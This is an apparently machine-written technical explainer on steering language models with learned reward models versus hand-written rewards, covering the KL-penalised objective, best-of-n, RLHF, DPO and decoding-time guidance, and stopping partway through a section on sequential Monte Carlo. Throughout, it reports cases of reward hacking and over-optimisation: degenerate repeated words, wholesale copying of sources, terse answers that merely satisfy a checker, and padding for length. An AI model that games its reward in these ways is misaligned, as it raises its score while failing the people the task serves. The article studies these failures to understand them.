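# Steering language models with a learned reward model instead of a hand-written reward

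## How a reward steers a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, samples one, appends it and repeats until the response ends. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over every response it could write, so submitting the same prompt a hundred times will usually produce many different answers of uneven quality.

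Steering a language model means changing its outputs towards a goal. One general way to do this is to use a reward, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers for better responses. Some rewards are hand-written, such as a word count, a check of the final answer, or a set of unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the right one). For qualities that nobody can write down as rules, such as helpfulness, developers train a second model on human or AI judgements and use its predictions as the reward. A steering algorithm can usually use either kind, since both take text and return a number. Hand-written rewards are quick to compute and their values are exact rather than predicted, so researchers first test many methods on them.

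A reward can act in four places. The simplest is selection, as in best-of-n, where the user samples n responses from the base model (the model before steering), scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. This leaves the model unchanged, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A reward can also act during decoding, when the model writes a response token by token, by shifting probability towards tokens expected to lead to a high score. *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do this, including heuristic search and learned estimates of how well a half-written response will turn out.

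Developers can also steer a model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes deeper inside the network on the way to each token. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes how early methods took the difference in activations between opposing prompts and added it during generation. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimise the added vectors against a reward for each prompt. Alternatively, developers can train the weights, the model's permanent parameters, so that high-scoring responses become more likely on every later prompt.

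### The shared objective

These interventions have little in common mechanically, but much of the literature starts from the same objective. Write π₀ for the base model, π for the steered model, x for the prompt, y for a response and r for the reward. The aim is to choose π so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the base model. Its size depends on λ, a positive number that the developer sets, and on the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

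KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

with the sum running over all responses y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It becomes large when the steered model puts much of its probability on responses that the base model would almost never write. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Without the penalty, the best policy would be to always produce the single highest-scoring response, however strange. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of human preference learning to pretrained language models, gives several reasons for keeping the penalty. It preserves variety and keeps the model within the range of text on which the reward is valid, which matters much more for a learned reward than for a word count. In the paper's style experiments, the penalty also helped define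 the task, because people were asked to judge style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* multiplies each response's base probability by the exponential of its reward divided by λ, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) shows that substituting the definition of π* turns the objective into λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π*. This holds for any reward r, so if r is badly mistaken, π* optimizes the wrong reward.

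Wang and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. A base model has two possible answers to a political question, a left-leaning one with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user prefers the neutral answer, so the left-leaning one has reward 1 and the neutral one reward 2. With λ = 1, the left-leaning answer gets weight 0.9 × e¹ ≈ 2.45 and the neutral answer 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 3.19, gives probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.23. The same arithmetic for other values of λ gives the following:

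| λ | Probability of neutral answer | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (base model) | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.86 | 1.58 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The results at the two ends of the table hold in general. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that one extreme of the trade-off returns the base model unchanged, and the other maximises reward over all outputs the base model can produce. In between, no other distribution with the same KL divergence achieves a higher average reward.

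Adding 10 to both rewards in the example changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels in Z(x), but doubling both has the same effect as halving λ. Wang and colleagues use this effect of scale to argue that the user's true preferences are not always the best reward to give the algorithm. If the rewards are 0 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, the neutral answer has probability 0.69 at λ = 1, and the user is better off, judged by the original preferences. They add that exaggerating the rewards too much encourages proxy gaming, where the model raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward.

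Real models can only approximate the tilted distribution. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many responses to enumerate, so developers work from samples, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). Entesari and colleagues note that methods that add vectors to a model's last internal state are further limited because they can produce only some distributions, which generally don't include the ideal one.

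Best-of-n has no λ, but n plays a similar role. When scores do not tie, its KL divergence from the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.64 nats for four samples and 5.9 for a thousand, so the divergence grows slowly with n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to place best-of-n on the same axis as trained models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a variant that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, and finds that it comes very near the ideal trade-off, with a KL divergence at most about 0.007 nats above that of the matching tilted distribution.

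### Where a learned reward comes from

Researchers usually train a reward model on comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give one response a consistent absolute score. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 from four responses and 36 from nine, and labeled each pair with the response that ranked higher.

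To turn labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce preferences. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean a coin flip, a lead of 1 means that the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to an older theory of choice, in which a person perceives the true value of each option plus some random noise and picks whichever looks better at that moment. Disagreement among raters is thus part of the model from the start. (In the political example, a reward gap of 1 would correspond to raters choosing the neutral answer 73% of the time. The steered model at λ = 1 still gives it only 23% of the time, because the base model leans so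 heavily the other way.)

The reward model itself is normally a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts its weights to minimise, averaged over all labelled pairs,

loss = −log P(winner preferred to loser)

When the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 for a tie and 1.31 when the preferred response scores 1 point lower, so training corrects the model most strongly on pairs it ranks wrongly by a wide margin. Since the loss depends only on differences between scores, their zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team set it after training by shifting the scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero.

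A reward model predicts what certain raters would prefer, and it inherits their inconsistency. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the team trained reward models on some groups of contractors and tested them on others, the models predicted the new group's preferences correctly 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. This small drop suggests the models had learned something more general than the habits of particular people, though they still got about 30% of the new group's preferences wrong.

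Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to update the language model's weights. Lambert describes three steps: training a language model that can follow instructions, collecting preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against that reward model. In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes tokens from high-scoring responses more likely and tokens from low-scoring ones less likely. InstructGPT's training also subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, as in the objective above.

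Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, keeps the training loop but usually drops the reward model. Lambert's example asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final answer from the response and compare it with 77, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the code runs the model's solution against unit tests. It either gives full reward only if every test passes or gives partial credit for the share that pass. A program or model that checks whether an answer is correct in this way is called a verifier.

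By contrast, a request to explain opportunity cost has no correct string to match. A good explanation has to be accurate, clear and pitched at the right reader, and a person or a model has to weigh those qualities against each other. The answer check returns 1 for "77" whatever the reasoning, and training doesn't change that. This may make it too narrow, but anyone can read the rule and see what it leaves out. A reward model's omissions are harder to find because they are encoded in millions or billions of weights. Its scores are also least certain on responses unlike those in its training data, and steering tends to produce such responses.

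### Two things "it works" can mean

To test whether steering with an imperfect score has helped, an experimenter needs another score to compare it with. Gao and colleagues supplied the terms "gold reward", for the score that stands for true quality in an experiment, and "proxy reward", for the imperfect score that the method optimises. In ordinary RLHF the gold standard is human judgement, which is expensive to collect in bulk. Gao and colleagues replaced it with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, used that model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They could then steer with a proxy and compute the gold score of every response at almost no cost. This gold reward is not hand-written, and it counts as the truth because the experimenters chose to treat it that way.

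A method that worked on a known reward transfers to a learned one only if it improves the quality that the learned model's score is supposed to represent. Raising the score tests only the optimiser, and there is no deep reason for a competent optimiser to fail. Improving quality also depends on the reward model. If steering goes too far, the score can keep rising while quality falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

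In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tested both a known reward and a learned one on a language model of 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. The known reward was a classifier trained on Amazon reviews that scored how positive a text was. Optimising its score directly worked. They then used the classifier to simulate a rater who always picked the more positive continuation, and trained a reward model only on the rater's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries, the learned reward steered the language model to nearly the same classifier score as optimising the classifier directly. However, the simulated rater never made a mistake.

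Ziegler and colleagues then moved to human raters and a larger model, with 774 million parameters, which they steered using 5,000 human comparisons. Raters preferred its positive continuations to the unsteered model's 88% of the time, and to those of a model optimised for the review classifier 77% of the time. The classifier had served as the true reward in the controlled experiment, but it was evidently a poorer guide to what people wanted than a few thousand of their own choices. Ziegler and colleagues cautioned that the raters came from the same company that had supplied the training labels, so the win rates showed that the model had fitted those raters' judgements but could not show that the judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

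Many later papers evaluate their methods only by the learned score. Entesari and colleagues tested their activation method on open models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, using unit tests as the reward for programming problems and a small public reward model for open-ended questions. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, their method passed 76.1% of tests and had an average reward-model score of 9.56, compared with 73.9% and 9.10 for best-of-n with the same number of samples. Passing tests is a large part of what people want from code. The reward-model score is harder to interpret because the same model steered and graded the responses, which the paper lists as a limitation. The 0.46 gain could reflect better answers, or answers that better fit what one small model scores highly. Distinguishing the two would require a judge that wasn't used for steering.

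## What success on a hand-written reward shows

Suppose a research team steers a small language model with a word count or a set of unit tests, the reward goes up, and the team recommends the method for use with a reward model. The recommendation rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The method raised a known reward.
2. A learned reward gives the method the same kind of signal, so the method will raise the learned score as well.
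3. A high learned score means high quality wherever the method takes the model.

If all three are true, the method will improve quality. The experiment establishes premise 1, at least for the model, reward and steering strength the team tried. It partly supports premise 2, because the origin of the scores may not matter to a method that only compares them. It gives no support to premise 3, because it treats the known reward as the truth, so a response with a high reward is good by definition.

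The mock sentiment experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, which used a review classifier as the true reward, shows how little premise 1 can mean on its own. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, training pushed the text towards whatever the classifier scored as positive, and the language model continued a passage of fiction with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Judged by reward alone, this counts as success, and someone has to read the text to see that something has gone wrong.

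A method that can't raise an exact, hand-written score will probably do no better with a learned estimate of a score. But a learned score that rises gradually may be easier to improve than a pass-or-fail test that nearly every response fails, because such a test gives the method little information. A hand-written reward is still a sensible first check.

### What changes with the swap

Replacing a hand-written reward with a learned one changes several properties at once:

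| Property | Hand-written reward | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Returns exactly what its rule defines | Returns an estimate of what raters would prefer |
| Repeatability | Same text, same score, in every correct copy | Stable while the weights are fixed, but retraining changes the scores |
| Validity on unusual text | The rule applies as written to any text | Errors can grow on text unlike the training data |
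| Known best output | Often easy to recognise or work out | Unknown, except for very short outputs |
| Cost per call | Usually tiny, though some test suites are slow | A run of a neural network, often with billions of parameters |
| Inspectability | People can read the rule | People have to infer the rule from the scores |

Exactness and validity on unusual text matter mainly for premise 3. Cost and repeatability matter for premise 2, because a method that works with a thousand free, consistent scores per prompt may not work with ten expensive ones. The remaining two affect how easy it is to notice a problem.

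A learned reward is less exact than a hand-written one, first because the raters who label its training data disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the most positive of four continuations, two of the paper's authors agreed about 62% of the time and two hired labellers agreed 38% of the time. Random choice would produce 25% agreement.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) show how hard it is to find out what a reward model favours. They used ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 candidates for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. One model ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top and "pathologist" near the bottom, with "killers" and "massacres".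 Models with similar training, even from the same developer, ranked the answers quite differently. Nine of the ten were in the top twenty of a public leaderboard, so a team choosing among them would have had little warning that its choice mattered.

An exhaustive search of this kind quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers. By contrast, when a rule asks for exactly 100 words, anyone can recognise a perfect response.

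When the reward is known, researchers can also check how close a method comes to the best possible result. Ziegler and colleagues used many samples from the base model to estimate the optimum for their sentiment reward, which is the tilted distribution. Their trained model fell well short of it after 2 million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap. With a learned score, the same calculation shows only how well the method optimises that score.

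The computation a reward requires is easier to quantify. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models on 95,373 prompts, with eight sampled responses per prompt and three or four passes through the data, or about 2 to 3 million responses. A short program can check all of them with little computation. The team also tried an AI judge as an additional reward. The stronger judge had 30 billion parameters and had to generate a score for each response, while the models being trained had 4 and 8 billion parameters.

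### Early experiments that made the swap

Several well-known papers each tested a single method on both a simple or simulated reward and a learned one, so we can check the argument against their results. In two of them, the "known" reward was itself a trained classifier.

After succeeding with human sentiment labels in place of simulated ones, Ziegler and colleagues applied the same method to summarisation, with 60,000 human labels, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and on posts from Reddit. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The researchers called these figures worrisome and found that the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, though it skipped irrelevant openings.

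The paper gives two explanations for this. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The authors judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. But this doesn't explain why labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary, 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. The second is that, as the authors suspected, some labellers may have been checking for copied sentences because that was quick.

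The optimiser worked here, and the reward model seems to have predicted the labellers fairly well. Premise 3 failed because the labels had drifted from the quality the researchers wanted. The earlier simulation could not have exposed this, since a simulated rater that always picks the higher classifier score doesn't take shortcuts. It also gave little indication of how much the method of data collection would matter. For sentiment, labelling only the base model's text worked as well as labelling new text throughout training, but for summarisation, labellers preferred the model trained on continually updated labels about 65% of the time.

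Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) made a more direct comparison in *Plug and Play Language Models*, using the same steering method with a hand-written reward and a learned one. Their method, PPLM, changes the model's activations but not its weights. Before each new token, it computes which small change to the stored activations for earlier tokens would raise the reward, and takes three to ten steps in that direction. It also adds a KL penalty and mixes the steered distribution with the original one. The authors warned that without these restraints, steering would soon produce "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples".

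The hand-written reward was a list of words for each of seven topics, such as science or religion. PPLM steered GPT-2, with 345 million parameters, to raise the total probability of the listed words. Human raters then judged whether the text was on topic, so the experiment measured more than the reward. Steering raised the share on topic from 11.1% to 46.9%, and to 51.7% when the researchers also generated several samples and kept the best. Average fluency fell slightly, from 3.60 to 3.52 out of 5. Related words that were not on the list also became more common, which suggests the method shifted the subject of the text and did not just insert keywords.

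For sentiment, the team replaced the word list with a small classifier trained on sentences from movie reviews. With steering and selection together, human raters judged that 73.7% of texts had the intended sentiment, up from 19.3%. The classifier therefore worked even on prompts unrelated to movies, such as "The potato". Steering without selection lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79, while the word lists lowered it only from 3.60 to 3.39, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the larger drop to the classifier alone.

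The paper also shows that its results could have been misleading without human raters. A second sentiment classifier, which wasn't used in the steering, found the intended sentiment in 52.2% of unsteered texts, while the raters found it in 19.3%. The gap was much larger for a comparison model, a GPT-2 fine-tuned for positive text by Ziegler and colleagues' method. The classifier rated 77.8% of its texts as positive, and the human raters 13.3%. In the same comparison, the raters judged 84.4% of PPLM's texts positive, but by the classifier alone the two methods would have looked about equally good. Short prompts may have put Ziegler and colleagues' model at a disadvantage, because they had trained it on longer excerpts from books.

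Two years later, Dathathri, Welbl, Glaese and others at DeepMind tested PPLM again on a harder quality, toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) describes three ways they tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic: removing toxic documents from its training data, rejecting outputs that a classifier flagged, and steering with PPLM. They scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier trained on online comments. When the original model generated 25 outputs per harmless prompt, at least one scored as toxic for 44% of prompts. PPLM alone reduced this to 25%, and all three methods together reduced it to 1%.

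Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, so the improvement was again real. But after strong intervention, they considered most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 for toxicity to be harmless. Steering had probably removed the texts that deserved high scores and left those that had received them by mistake. In the version with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Filtering also reduced the model's ability to predict text about and by marginalised groups, more than it did for other groups. The classifier's score was therefore a reasonable guide to toxicity in the original model's output but a poor one after steering. Premise 3 rules out this possibility.

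The third case is a training method that now has many descendants. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. They start from the tilted distribution and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + λ log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute, cancels. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ then depends only on how much more likely each response is under the steered model than under the base model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the steered model's weights until these probabilities fit the labels.

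To measure how well DPO optimises, the authors needed a reward they could compute. They gave GPT-2 Large the first two to eight tokens of 25,000 movie reviews and sampled four continuations of each. For each of the six possible pairs of continuations, a sentiment classifier labelled the more positive text as the winner. The authors then recorded average classifier score and KL divergence over 22 training runs with different methods and settings. DPO reached the highest score at every divergence. It beat proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier.

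This is good evidence about optimisation. Both methods pursue the same objective, and when PPO used the true reward, errors in the reward can't explain its lower scores. The result is not evidence about quality beyond what the classifier measures. The paper calls the classifier the ground truth, but an appendix mentions that the authors had switched to a larger one because the default one's rewards were "somewhat inaccurate". A strict ground truth cannot be inaccurate, so they were evidently judging the classifier by whether the text really sounded positive.

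Summarisation and dialogue had no known reward, so the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge. It chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. This supports transfer, since the same method came out ahead, but the margin was modest and depended partly on the judge's instructions. When GPT-4 compared the two methods directly and was asked which summary covered the important points better, it chose DPO 47% of the time, which put PPO slightly ahead. With conciseness added to the question, it chose DPO 54% of the time. People chose DPO 58% of the time. The researchers used the wording that matched people more closely, which they could identify only because they had also collected human judgements. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left open how over-optimisation would appear in DPO.

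### Hand-written rewards can mislead too

Hand-written rewards can be risky too. A rule measures its target exactly, but that target may be a small part of what the user wants. Using a hand-written reward relies on a counterpart to Premise 3, that passing the rule means doing the task, and this assumption can fail in the same way.

Benchmarks for instruction following often attach a checkable constraint to an ordinary request, such as requiring exactly five numbers in the response. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one such request without the constraint by giving a full explanation, which three AI judges scored 9.33 out of 10 on average. With the constraint, its entire answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the judges gave it 2.00. The program that checks the constraint counted five numbers and gave the answer full marks.

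Training on such checks makes this behaviour more common. The team trained open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations, rewarding them only for satisfying the constraints. The average share of satisfied constraints rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Where the original model had failed the check and the trained one passed, quality fell by 2.05 points. The smallest model's answers shrank from an average of 485 tokens to 152. The AI judge's scores could be biased, but it is hard to attribute a falling score to bias when it comes with a threefold cut in length.

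A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem. At the highest setting the team tried, the smallest model kept its original quality of 3.98 but learned almost nothing, with its constraint score rising only from 22.22% to 23.00%. The researchers then added a proxy for quality, which rewarded responses that had a high probability under the base model when it was given the request without the constraint. The trained model exploited this too by writing long, repetitive text, and quality fell to 1.91. Giving the bonus only within a limited range of likelihoods worked better, raising constraint satisfaction to 34.64% on average across the five configurations, with quality at 4.59.

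Adding more rules helps only if they cover what the existing rules miss. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) combines scripts for format and length with AI-judged criteria for style and coherence, but still describes the combination as a proxy that stops tracking whether the model did the task when optimisation is strong. Checks on final answers can have similar gaps. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately uses a flawed check on a task where the model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The check covers only the last pair, so an answer with only that pair right earns as much as a fully correct one.

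Being able to inspect code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a mistake in time. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model on human sentiment labels, a change to their code reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote fluent English, but training now pushed it toward the text that labellers would rate lowest. Because the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else. The error was in ordinary, readable code, but the researchers were asleep and didn't find out until the run had finished.

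Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested which rules come close to a learned reward. They built transparent rewards from simple features and used them to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two sets of prompts, one from Anthropic and one called AlpacaFarm. Every 500 training steps, they scored the model's answers to 805 separate prompts with StarlingRM, a 34-billion-parameter reward model that served as the gold reward. A transparent reward passed if the gold score kept rising along with it.

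Kim and Seo's simplest reward was the number of words divided by 100. The gold score improved for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily while the answers grew longer. An earlier study had found that rewarding length alone was effective. Kim and Seo suggest that this was because its training runs lasted at most 400 steps, too few to reach the decline.

They then multiplied in further features: the share of three-word sequences that were not repeats, and the similarity between question and answer according to a pretrained text-retrieval model. The final version treated questions differently by type. For open-ended questions it rewarded long, relevant answers, and for questions with a definite answer it dropped the length term and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. The table gives the rank correlation between each reward and the gold score over the course of training,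 where 1 means that they always rose together:

| Transparent reward | Anthropic prompts | AlpacaFarm prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Different rewards by question type | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A carefully designed transparent reward can track a learned one closely, at least on general helpfulness and for 5,000 steps. In a longer run with other base models, the gold score levelled off after about 5,000 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 for a 13-billion-parameter one. The final reward was only partly hand-written, since it relied on the retrieval model for relevance and on GPT-4 to sort the questions.

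The hand-written reward was also much worse than StarlingRM at the usual test for reward models, picking the better of two responses: it was right 59.5% of the time, against 85.1%. Yet on the AlpacaFarm prompts, training on it left the model's score on a separate collection of language tasks unchanged at 34.9, while training on StarlingRM cut that score to 17.3. StarlingRM produced the higher win rate when GPT-4 compared chat answers, 44.0% against 37.2%. Kim and Seo acknowledge that their gold reward, StarlingRM, may not match the true one, and the drop on other tasks is a reason to take that seriously. The hand-written reward's correlation of 0.99 with StarlingRM shows that it reproduced the direction of StarlingRM's preferences during training, including any that people would not share.

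## What different steering methods need from a reward

Premise 2 of the previous section's argument was that a learned reward gives a steering method the same kind of signal as a hand-written one. Whether this is true depends on how the method uses the reward. Some methods only compare the scores of finished responses. Others depend on the size of the gaps between scores, on scores for half-written text, or on a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. Learned rewards provide some of these better than others.

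### Order and scale

Best-of-n picks whichever of the n responses has the largest r(x, yᵢ), so only the order of the scores matters. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 50 and 9,000. A learned reward can therefore misjudge every gap between scores, as long as it ranks the best response first. Replacing a hand-written reward with a learned one mainly affects ties. Many programs may pass the same unit tests, and best-of-n then returns one of them arbitrarily. A learned reward almost always produces a single winner, even among responses that people would consider equally good.

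A softer version of the method draws one of the n responses at random, with probability

wᵢ = exp(r(x, yᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ)/λ)

which approximates the tilted distribution when n is large. Now the gaps matter. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, build a search method on weights of this kind, which they call AISP. It adds random vectors to the model's last internal state, one vector per token position, and generates n responses with n different sets of vectors. The reward model scores the responses, and AISP computes

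wᵢ ∝ exp( r(x, yᵢ)/λ − ((1 − α)/σ²) Σₜ ûₜ · vₜⁱ )

where vₜⁱ is the random vector at position t of response i, ûₜ is the mean from which the method drew it, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second term pulls the search back towards the base model, more weakly as α approaches 1. The weighted average of the vectors becomes the new mean, and the next round starts from there. After 32 rounds of 32 responses, AISP returns the best of the 1,024. As λ approaches zero, the top response takes all the weight, and a single round of AISP becomes best-of-n.

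Kanai and colleagues tuned λ separately for two learned reward models, UltraRM (13 billion parameters) and Eurus (7 billion). They steered Llama 3 8B on prompts from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit questions and answers. The best λ was 0.3 for UltraRM and 240 for Eurus, because the two models score on very different scales. If two responses score 100 points apart, the better one gets about 1.5 times the weight of the other at λ = 240, but practically all the weight at λ = 0.3. With a hand-written reward between 0 and 1, a response scoring 1 would get only 0.4% more weight than one scoring 0 at λ = 240. A λ that worked for a word count or a set of tests is therefore almost no help in choosing one for a reward model.

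The reward may not reveal a poor choice of λ. On 100 SHP prompts with UltraRM, Kanai and colleagues found that the reward stayed at about −2.1 when they lowered λ from 1 to 0.1, while the KL divergence from the base model rose from 19 to 141. That extra distance might be harmless if the reward were exact, but it takes the model further from the text on which a learned reward's scores are reliable.

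Wang and colleagues deal with scale by limiting the reward to values between 0 and a maximum B. They prove that the best such reward for the user is B for responses whose true reward is above a threshold and 0 for those below it. The threshold equals the average true reward of the resulting steered model. The rewards of 0 and 3 in the earlier political example have this form, with B = 3. Their bound on the KL divergence grows with B/λ, so the developer can limit how far the model moves regardless of the reward model's original scale. In practice they replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve, because a small error near the threshold would otherwise change the reward from 0 to B.

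### Scores for unfinished text

Methods that steer during decoding have to judge a response before the model has finished writing it. ARGS, short for "alignment as reward-guided search", does this in the most direct way. For each candidate v for the next token, it computes

score(v) = logit(v) + w · r(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ v)

and picks the candidate with the highest score. The logit is the number that the model converts into v's probability, and w sets the strength of steering. Kanai and colleagues ran ARGS with 32 candidates per position and responses of up to 128 tokens. One response could therefore require 4,096 calls to the reward model, nearly all of them on unfinished text.

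An ordinary reward model isn't trained to score partial responses, so its scores for them may not be sensible. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that training with the Bradley–Terry loss on full responses may leave arbitrary scores on partial ones. The loss has no term for a partial response, so two reward models can have the same scores on every full response but different scores on every partial one.

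There is some evidence that this matters in practice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ARGS on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Steering lowered the average reward of the finished responses from 5.89 to 5.46, but GPT-4 preferred them to the dataset's reference answers 72% of the time, up from 58% without steering. The scores on partial text apparently contained useful information, but adding them at every token didn't raise the reward of the finished response. Kanai and colleagues had worse results with UltraRM. On SHP, ARGS brought Vicuna's average reward to −11.97, against −1.78 for best-of-n. Comparing one response with the best of 1,024 exaggerates that gap, but the similarity between prompt and response also fell from 0.66 to 0.07, so the text was largely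 unrelated to the prompt. They attribute this to using a whole-response reward model on single tokens.

The tilted distribution shows what a score for partial text should be. To sample from it one token at a time, a method needs

π*(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ∝ π₀(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · exp(V(y₁ … yₜ₋₁ v)/λ)

V(prefix) = λ log E[exp(r(x, y)/λ)]

where the average runs over all the ways in which the base model might complete the prefix. Nobody can compute V exactly, so each method approximates it or substitutes something simpler. Controlled decoding trains a separate model, a prefix scorer, to predict the average reward of the completions. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes the reward of the best possible completion instead. It trains the reward model on full responses in the usual way, alternating with a second loss that pulls the score of each partial text towards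 the score of its best next token.

These definitions can rank prefixes differently even when the reward is perfect. Suppose half of the completions of prefix A have reward 0 and half have reward 2, while every completion of prefix B has reward 1.1. B is better by average reward, at 1.1 against 1.0. A is better by the exact formula with λ = 1, at 1.43 against 1.1. A is also better by best completion, at 2 against 1.1, although the model has only an even chance of writing a completion with reward 2.

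As a third remedy, *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* trains the reward model directly on partial responses, giving each one the label of the full response. This gives partial text a defined score, but the labels are crude. If a response loses because of a mistake in its last line, the training data still marks its beginning as the loser, even if that beginning was excellent.

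Better estimates of the reward for partial text also don't correct errors in the reward itself. In Kong and colleagues' tests on Falcon-7B, controlled decoding with a prefix scorer reached an average reward of 4.40, the highest of any method they tried. Their own method, RE-Control, reached 3.51, but GPT-4 preferred its responses to the reference answers 58% of the time, against 50% for controlled decoding. They suspect that controlled decoding over-optimised the reward, which is consistent with the lower diversity and relevance of its text. With 300 prompts, the 8-point gap is moderately strong evidence.

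Twisted sequential Monte Carlo is more tolerant of poor values. It keeps a population of partial responses and extends each one by a token. It then weights each response by how much the token changed its estimated value:

weight = ψ(y₁ … yₜ) / ψ(y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

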